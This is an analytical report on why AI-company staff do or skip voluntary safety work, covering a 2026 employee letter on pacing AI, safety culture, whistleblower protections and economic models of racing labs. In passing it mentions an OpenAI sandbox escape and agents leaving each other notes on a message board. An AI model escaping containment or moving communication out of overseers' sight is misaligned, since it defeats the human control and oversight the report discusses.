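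*A meta-analysis of the relationship between occupational commitment and job performance* drew on 69 studies and found that people committed to their occupation do more citizenship work. But the research profession has less influence on AI staff than medicine has on doctors, partly because AI researchers have no licence to lose. Their profession also mainly rewards discoveries, and a new capability often makes a better discovery than a new safeguard. Professional pride does protect accuracy, so an engineer who would never argue with a vice-president about a launch date may still refuse to put her name to a misleading graph.

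The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and online forums whose members want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. It is the only one of the five groups whose purpose is safety, and it has members inside and outside the companies. If leogao's estimate in the previous section is right, though, most staff at OpenAI don't belong to it. Members disagree about whether a good member should work at an AI developer at all, so identifying with the community might lead one engineer to run the extra test and another to resign.

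Voluntary safety work is meant to benefit the public, but the public is hard to identify with. Its members don't meet as a group, and none of them will notice if an engineer skips a voluntary safety test. People often feel most strongly about a group when it has a rival, and the public's obvious rival here would be the AI companies, one of which employs the engineer. An engineer who wants to serve the public may therefore do so through a smaller group that claims to serve it too. How much the public benefits then depends largely on whether that claim is true.

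An employee will usually identify with several of these groups at once. It isn't clear whether this helps. Sidorenkov and Borokhovski mention one study in which people who identified strongly with both their workgroup and their organisation did more extra-role work, and another in which the combination reduced it. The combination seems likely to help when both groups want the same thing. At a company that is proud of its caution, a safety researcher can identify with both the company and her profession without conflict until the company has to choose between caution and a launch.

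### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

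Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. A later copy of the site shows 1,171, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 the day after publication. He also relayed Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff at three companies who had signed by the evening of the 28th.

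| Employer | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable guide to headcount, and because the Google signatories include a security officer from its cloud business, who may not be among the 10,219. thezvi also noticed that xAI was missing and that well-known researchers had signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

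The letter could be evidence that employees identify with something larger than their firms, but there are simpler explanations. Fortune (2026) noted that it brought together companies that normally compete fiercely, and quoted the founder of a watchdog group who found the agreement "striking".

Signing takes about a minute, but nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) chose to stay anonymous, according to a copy of the list recorded by akrolsmir (2026). They evidently saw some risk in putting their names to the statement, even though their own chief scientist or chief executive might have signed it. They also gave up any public credit, which makes it hard to argue that they signed to look good.

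Support from company leaders is a bigger problem for this evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. An engineer who identified only with Anthropic therefore had good reason to sign, and Anthropic's high share may reflect loyalty to the company as much as concern for the world. The 253 signatures from Google and Meta in akrolsmir's count are somewhat better evidence, since neither Stan nor thezvi names those companies as endorsers, though senior people there also signed.

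The signatories also asked the government to act, not their employers, and did not call for a slowdown now. A mechanism that slowed every developer equally would set each of them back less than slowing down alone, so even an employee who cared only about her company's position could support it. thezvi, who admires the letter, says it attracted so many people because the drafters wrote of "pacing" where others had written of a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. By contrast, only thirteen current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked the companies themselves for concessions, including an end to agreements that forbid staff to criticise them.

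People can agree without feeling that they belong together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge remedies pluralistic ignorance without requiring a shared identity. Two other signatories of the same request had quite different groups in mind. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about the public interest, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote as a foreign national about "the liberties of the free world".

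The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees at rival companies share a worry, but weak evidence that they think of one another as "we". It also doesn't show that most staff share the worry. By Trask's count, about 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed by the end of the first day, although many of them may not have seen the letter yet.

### The Coalition and what followed

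Better evidence came in September, after Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, publicly resigned from Anthropic. According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his warnings in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, many of them hoping to organise. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. The "we" clearly refers to worried staff rather than the company, though perhaps only to those at Anthropic. Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. A pause could be expensive for their employers, and a worker who asks an executive for one in person can't stay anonymous.

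The same week, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Three weeks before the letter, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had concluded that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier safety promises. Mishkin encouraged people who were thinking about resigning to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

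The Coalition, unlike the letter, is directed at the companies, so joining it is a better sign that an employee puts another group ahead of her employer. But workers at rival firms can also organise because they want the same thing, as trade union members do, without feeling much attachment to each other. A harder test would be whether Anthropic employees in the Coalition publicly support OpenAI employees who criticise Anthropic.

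Executives took a similar position to their staff. In the week Coxon resigned, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed it. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who agree on little else, called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new agency to regulate AI.

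Other causes of these developments are at least as plausible as the letter. Nine people told the New York Times that employees at three companies had gathered to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face attack, which came before the letter, and Coxon's resignation attracted worldwide attention of its own. Amodei had argued for regulation the previous year, so his essay may show only that he had not changed his mind. The companies also feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. This gave them a commercial reason to want the government involved, which might help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were comfortable with a letter addressed to Washington.

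The executives' agreement did not prevent OpenAI's sandbox escape on 20 September. California's lawsuit in November concerned one company's failures and fell far short of the international effort the signatories had requested.

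## Organisational culture and the freedom to speak up

An executive who calls for caution in public may still push through a doubtful launch. Staff who work on that launch will probably learn more from it than from the executive's statements. What they learn affects whether they bother to run an extra test and whether they dare to report the result.

### Culture, climate and psychological safety

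People often use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably, although they mean different things. Safety culture is the broader term and covers the habits, values and assumptions about danger that an organisation has built up over years, including many its members no longer notice. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it conflicts with speed or output. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire, and it can change within months.

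Amy Edmondson, a management scholar, defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. Among the 51 teams she studied at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better.

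A team can have psychological safety without a good safety climate, or the reverse. If everyone on a research team speaks freely but knows that launches come first, the team will hear every objection and overrule most of them. Another team's manager may care intensely about safety but humiliate anyone who raises a false alarm. He would delay a launch for a real danger, but he may not hear about it in time.

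Edmondson's earlier research in hospitals found that nursing units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. Similarly, an AI developer may receive more warnings after a change of manager because employees are more willing to speak up, even if its models are no more dangerous.

*Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a review of research on software developers, found that psychological safety is closely associated with team performance, communication and trust. But it describes the evidence as uneven and calls for more studies that follow teams over time. Without those, it is hard to tell whether feeling safe makes a team successful or the reverse. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the wider research measures productivity and profit more often than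 safety.

### How staff work out what counts

Almost every manager says that safety matters, so staff learn little from hearing it. They learn more from what a manager does when safety and speed conflict, because one who cares mainly about speed will rarely delay a launch.

An invented example shows how much one decision can matter. An engineer thinks it equally likely that her manager puts safety first or speed first. She expects a safety-first manager to act on a serious warning 80% of the time, and a speed-first manager to do so 20% of the time. She will give up a weekend to run a test nobody asked for if she thinks there is at least a 40% chance that her manager would act on a bad result. She currently puts the chance at 50%, so she runs the test.

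Then she sees him launch a product despite a colleague's serious warning. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, her estimate of the chance that he puts safety first falls from 50% to 20%. She now sees only a 32% chance that he would act on her next warning, so she stops running tests.

If 95% of safety-first managers and 90% of speed-first managers give speeches about safety, hearing one raises the engineer's estimate that her manager puts safety first only from 20% to 21%. Seeing him delay a launch because of a warning would raise it back to 50%, and she would start testing again. But he may never get the opportunity. If his engineers have stopped looking for problems, they have no warnings to bring him, and he may take their silence as a sign that all is well.

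The engineer could also be wrong about the man who dismissed her colleague's warning. He may have had a good reason, and explaining it would have limited the damage. Companies face a similar problem when they fire people. Employees who suspect that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for their views will be more careful about what they say, even if the company's account of the firings is correct.

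### Evidence from hazardous industries

Neal and Griffin tested part of this sequence in an Australian hospital. In *A Study of the Lagged Relationships Among Safety Climate, Safety Motivation, Safety Behavior, and Accidents* (2006), they surveyed staff twice and compared the answers with five years of accident records. Motivation to work safely rose more between the surveys in work groups that had a better safety climate in the first. Motivated staff later reported more safety participation, meaning contributions beyond the required procedures, but motivation did not predict a similar change in compliance. Groups whose safety behaviour improved later had fewer accidents.

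Meta-analyses support this. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis linked a better safety climate to both compliance and participation, and the link with participation was stronger. This makes sense, because a company can check whether employees wear their helmets but has to rely on goodwill for much of their participation. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, found that safety behaviour was most closely related to employees' knowledge and motivation, followed closely by safety climate. Of all the factors examined, the work group's safety climate was most strongly associated with accidents and injuries.

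These are correlations, but at least one experiment suggests that managers can cause the change. Dov Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, told supervisors at a maintenance centre each week how often their workers reported discussing safety with them. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved, while a comparison group showed no such changes.

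Applying this research to AI developers requires caution because much of it relies on self-reports and its main outcome is physical injury, which happens often enough to count. An AI developer, by contrast, might go years without a catastrophe whatever its climate, so it can't tell from its accident record whether its culture is working.

The most important difference between these workers and AI engineers is that a nurse or a maintenance worker may be the one who gets hurt. Self-interest gives such workers a reason to take care even under a bad manager. AI engineers seldom have that reason, so their managers' attitudes could matter more. Those attitudes could also matter less, if people who never see the danger find it hard to care whatever their managers do.

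### What AI practitioners reported up to 2023

Research on AI practitioners consists mostly of interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, only two of which were controlled experiments. The best-known interview studies date from 2020 to 2023 and mainly concern people who worked on fairness, transparency and similar issues in commercial products, work that companies called AI ethics or responsible AI.

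*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) was among the first studies of how culture and structure at major companies helped or hindered practitioners in this work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is more detailed. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may well have missed those with the most to report.

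The interviewees found their colleagues friendly and broadly supportive. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer whom Ali and colleagues call Morgan said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Ethics staff couldn't order changes, so they had to persuade people. One found out who had the most influence on each product team and made sure that person attended his presentations. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

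Performance targets made persuasion harder. An intern called James had to look for evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing the spread of harmful content. He never saw such evidence. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could undo working relationships that an ethics employee had spent months building.

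A manager can assume there are no safety problems because nobody reports any. A director called Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that, because the company was well managed, "issues like that rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Most of these interviewees had ethics jobs, so much of their work was assigned. But they still had to persuade other teams to cooperate, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs." An engineer who takes up a safety problem on her own initiative has even less standing to ask for help.

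The problem also exists outside AI and large technology companies. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers which ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. Their 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees came from five continents, and some worked for non-profits, contractors or firms outside the technology industry. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because of insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives. Much training helps engineers to recognise ethical problems, but that would not have been enough here.

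### Bonuses for hazard reports

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews about hazard analysis, the practice of working out in advance how a system could fail. Only eight of the 37 people approached took part, and four of those worked in industry, so the findings are suggestive at best. Some of the obstacles described were petty. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer said that other engineers withheld details from the safety team because they didn't consider the team technical enough.

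Fear of blame is a more serious obstacle. Interviewees said it had discouraged organisations from looking for hazards, because finding them might make the organisations culpable. The fear is understandable, since a company that finds a danger and launches anyway has created evidence against itself. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on warning signs that the company allegedly ignored or missed. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that engineers not run unrequested tests, or at least not put them in writing.

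One interviewee had worked at a company that encouraged staff to submit papers on possible hazards. Employees received a bonus if a failure they had reported later occurred. This avoids one problem with paying for safety work, because staff gain nothing by submitting many trivial reports. Inventing a hazard is also much harder when it has to occur before the company pays.

But the scheme also pays nothing when a warning prevents a failure. Suppose an engineer reports a fault with a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the bonus is $5,000. Her expected bonus is $500 if the company ignores her report and nothing if it repairs the fault. She is unlikely to hope for a disaster over $500, but the company should reward her for helping to prevent failures, not for predicting them correctly. It could pay when an independent reviewer confirms that the fault was real, whether or not it caused harm.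 The interviews don't show whether the bonus produced more or better reports.

### More recent evidence

Companies have since turned some of this voluntary work into jobs. In the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, individual advocates often started the work. Developers discovered biases by chance, and some informal fairness checks began as conversations between colleagues. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles, regular procedures and internal tools. Good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. A researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

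Companies' priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and in some studies practitioners said colleagues avoided it because other projects had more resources. This seems worse at start-ups, which are fighting to survive. The review covers industry in general up to August 2025, so it offers little evidence on how the largest AI developers treat the risk of a model escaping its sandbox.

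A survey of 421 software developers suggests that many have doubts they don't act on. Researchers in Oslo commissioned it in 2024, and IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported the results. More than half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. They might not act as they predicted, but few people would understate their principles in a survey.

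### What speaking up costs

Exhaustion is probably the most common harm to employees who do voluntary safety work. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed, and that their members burn out because they must go beyond their formal roles to keep the work going. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experiences with AI bias, describes emotional and moral fatigue among people who feel alone in arguing for fairness. It attributes part of the strain to conflict between these people's own standards and their organisations' incentives. If that is right, a shorter working week would relieve only some of the strain.

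Career risks are less common but more visible. Dave, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Interviewees also said that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this risk. One thought these people were often the most committed to the work, so the employees most willing to volunteer may also be those whose careers are most at risk.

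*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) discusses Gebru's case and Microsoft's decision to lay off an AI ethics team. Widder argues that the field's respect for numbers can make complaints based on experience seem less legitimate. An engineer who is uneasy about a model's behaviour but has no benchmark score to support the concern could face a similar problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI employee who found it odd that agents were leaving each other notes might have struggled to quantify why it mattered.

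### OpenAI's dispute over safety culture

The most prominent complaint about culture at an AI developer came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and his team had struggled to get computing power.

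In reply, Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record of raising awareness of the risks and preparing to release systems safely. They also said it was acceptable for safety standards to delay a release.

Leike had a stake in the dispute. The head of any research team wants more computing power, and he had lost an argument about how to divide it. But his complaint was partly about something other people could check, and several of them told Fortune that his team never received anything close to the promised 20%. If they were right, OpenAI's staff had seen the company put other uses of its chips ahead of a public commitment to safety. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders left.

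The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements became public in the same week. Besides threatening people's vested shares, the agreements forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed, so current staff had no way of knowing why a former colleague had gone quiet. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to shares. Vox then published company documents containing the relevant terms, some of them signed by him. OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the obligation not to criticise it, except where the obligation was mutual.

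That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements could discourage staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to do so. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

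### Reporting channels

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI developers particularly need a "speak-up culture", because staff may discover new risks by accident. It compares this with the "just culture" of aviation, in which people can report problems without retaliation. It also recommends giving staff a way to report anonymously, and says that every part of a company's culture ultimately depends on what senior leaders communicate about risk.

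Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used similar ideas to score the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. On general risk culture, eight companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia did best, with 75%, partly for committing to regular safety drills. The scores for speaking up varied much more:

| Company | Score for speak-up culture | Reason |
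|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, and limits on non-disparagement terms |
| G42 | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to deal with them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government agencies |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation in the framework |

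Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies scored 10% or lower here too, but OpenAI's 25% leaves only seven that could have.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and the researchers warn that practice may differ. OpenAI, for example, has a separate policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the assessment. xAI scored well, although nobody had noticed its staff among the signatories of the July 2026 letter, and there may be innocent reasons for that. But an employee deciding whether to speak up will care more about what happened to the last person who did than about what the framework says.

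### Legal protection

California's SB 53 now protects some employees of AI developers from retaliation if they tell the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter.

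But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is far more likely to cover a member of a safety team than an engineer who builds chat features and notices something alarming, even though the engineer is the one volunteering a warning. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. In Europe, staff who report breaches of the AI Act have had similar protection since August 2026. Neither protection helps much if what she noticed is dangerous but legal, as an agents' message board probably was in May.

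*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most whistleblower protections cover employees rather than contractors, and that extending them to contractors could improve accountability but might require additional reporting channels. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer are not its employees either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they take serious findings first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. It also recommends protecting them from retaliation by both the developer and their own employer, but acknowledges that a reporting route outside the company may be hard to establish while such assessments are voluntary.

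Even a strong whistleblower law mostly helps after an employer has retaliated. Under many American statutes, a court can order the employer to reinstate a whistleblower and pay substantial damages, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These remedies are valuable, but an engineer with unvested shares may not want to risk losing the lawsuit, or being unhappy in her job if she is reinstated.

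In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examine cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. They conclude that a government whistleblower programme will work better if it offers money, protection, anonymity and advice to people who are still deciding whether to report. Crowding out seems a minor worry here, since a reward has to compensate for the loss of a career rather than a few hours of work. But case studies of people who blew the whistle can't show what would have persuaded those who stayed silent, and most voluntary safety work never involves a regulator.

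### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues argue that culture grows out of a company's history and its distribution of power. They consider it a mistake for a developer to try to order a better culture through a training course, a hotline and a slogan. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they object to engineers who treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. A hotline doesn't make anyone safer if the same incentives remain, and it may do harm if executives believe it has solved the problem.

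They are right about slogans, but managers can still influence safety. Zohar's supervisors changed their workers' behaviour by talking with them about safety more often, and Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training can substantially improve safety. Both approaches change how people treat each other at work.

Kroll and colleagues' stronger point is that permission to object is different from influence. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Decision-makers heard the warnings and launched anyway. Appointing an official critic doesn't solve this problem. In experiments, assigned devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent wasn't genuine or the group saw it as a formality. An AI developer could therefore have excellent psychological safety and still ignore its staff's concerns.

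As a remedy, they suggest deciding in advance which warnings will be decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A team that promises 99.9% availability has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that budget, new launches can wait until it is stable again. Leaders can usually overrule this, but they have to account for it afterwards. An AI developer could similarly agree, before running a test, which result would delay a launch. An engineer with a bad result could then ask her manager to keep to the agreement, rather than having to ask for a favour.

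This works for reliability partly because downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, Kroll and colleagues think only outside pressure, such as regulation, will make leaders keep the agreement. The approach also works only for problems that someone has thought to test for.

Another objection is that dedicated individuals can hide the absence of a procedure. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that companies should build ethical checks into development instead of relying on the moral resolve of isolated practitioners. Ali and colleagues found that when ethics work depended on personal relationships, some problems received attention while equally serious ones did not. Suppose one engineer quietly catches a flaw before each of five launches. Her company's records show five successful launches, so it sees no reason to change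 anything. A reorganisation then moves her to another team, and a flaw in the sixth launch reaches the public because nobody else checks for it.

This is a good reason to learn from volunteers but not to discourage them, because a developer can't write a procedure for a danger that nobody has noticed. The developer could treat each flaw that a volunteer finds as a near miss and investigate why the normal process didn't catch it.

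## Competition between AI developers

Investigating a near miss takes time, and a rival may launch its next model before the investigation ends. Many researchers think this pressure reduces safety work, both assigned and voluntary. But others have found that people do more for their colleagues when their group has a rival, so competition might also lead more employees to volunteer for safety work.

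### Why a race leaves less for safety

A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this worry as a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI's completion.

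The main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and whichever firm succeeds is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The key assumption, as in the earlier illustration of pay, is that whatever a firm spends on safety does nothing for its speed. This assumption is reasonable for chips, but less so for safety tests that also catch bugs.

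Firms in the model may race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe is worth −900, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the expected value of winning is 95 − 45, or 50. If more firms join and the chance rises to 15%, that falls to 85 − 135, or −50. But losing to an equally careless rival has an expected value of −135, so the firm still wants to win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive can therefore sincerely fear AI and still press staff to go faster.

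In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources reduce the danger when few firms compete but increase it when many do. An engineer who does voluntary safety work at weekends in effect gives her employer more resources, because her managers can move paid staff from safety work to faster development. If the model is right, whether her work makes the public safer depends partly on how many rivals her employer has.

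### What happens to a safety gain

Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own loss when choosing its speed. Labs that finish earlier are also more likely to win a commercial prize.

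Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a lab in a race, that hurdle is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what they stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same speed for every lab, the hurdle would be just r, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying.

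| Situation | Hurdle for a month's delay | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all, chosen in the labs' joint interest | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. He acknowledges that the large role of the prize therefore follows partly from how he set up the model.

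Gan's most important finding for a volunteer is that labs cancel part of any safety gain by racing faster. In his model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and labs don't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But once safety knowledge has removed more of the danger, waiting another month removes less, so the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe ends up at 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Labs also race faster when he requires each of them to use 25% of its computing power for safety. They put all the rest into capability research, although the chance of catastrophe still falls to about 54%.

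An engineer who invents a better safety test might therefore expect to lose up to a third of its benefit, which is discouraging but still leaves most of it. In Gan, safety research also improves at every lab at once, whereas her test helps other labs only if her employer shares it. Managers can respond only to safety work they know about. If she quietly rechecks a result, the launch schedule stays the same, but managers may cite a much-praised new safeguard as a reason to launch sooner.

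### When rivals hold back

Firms that care only about profit can still have reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the danger is low, but hold back if it is high because a firm that pulls ahead endangers its own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

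Better safety research encourages restraint in this model, which seems to contradict Gan. When safety knowledge grows faster, firms that limit their development to its pace can also move faster, so they give up less profit by being cautious. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the two firms do better by matching its pace than by racing once the yearly risk of disaster from racing reaches 5%. If safety advances at 80% of that speed, a 2% risk is enough. A firm might still be tempted to pull ahead at these levels of risk, so lasting restraint may require a higher risk.

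The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that some speed is perfectly safe, while in Gan's model every capable system carries some danger. In both models, firms speed up as safety improves, but only Fudenberg and Koh's model has cautious firms that stay at a safe speed. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI. Fudenberg and Koh's is more encouraging for an engineer who works on safety, because under it her work makes it easier for her employer to be careful.

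Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can develop a model unseen for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Employees are often the only people who know how capable an unreleased model is. A confidentiality policy protects the company's ideas, but it may also prevent rivals from finding out that the company has kept a promise to show restraint.

### An experiment with people in a race

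Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and had them play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a company forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it earned more in that round whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest when the race ended won a prize.

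A player who won the race after working unsafely in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all her earnings, depending on which of the three versions of the game she played. Working unsafely in half of the rounds halved that chance. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would choose safe work more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The researchers later added the 10% version to see whether a much lower risk would make a clearer difference, but it had no significant effect on choices after the first round.

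A search for other patterns showed that players responded to their rivals. When a player had just worked safely and was level with her rival, her odds of choosing unsafe work next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. That would raise a 40% chance to about 55%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. When both players had just worked safely, each step behind raised the odds by about a third, which would raise a 40% chance to about 47%.

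Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is the weaker of the two. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns shows that one round's choice caused the next.

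In the experiment, a winner's recklessness could harm only the winner, not the public. Each player ran a whole company, so the experiment did not include employees either. But staff at AI developers often hear about their rivals. If they react as the players did, a rumour that a rival has skipped its safety tests may discourage voluntary safety work more than news that the rival is ahead.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

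Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

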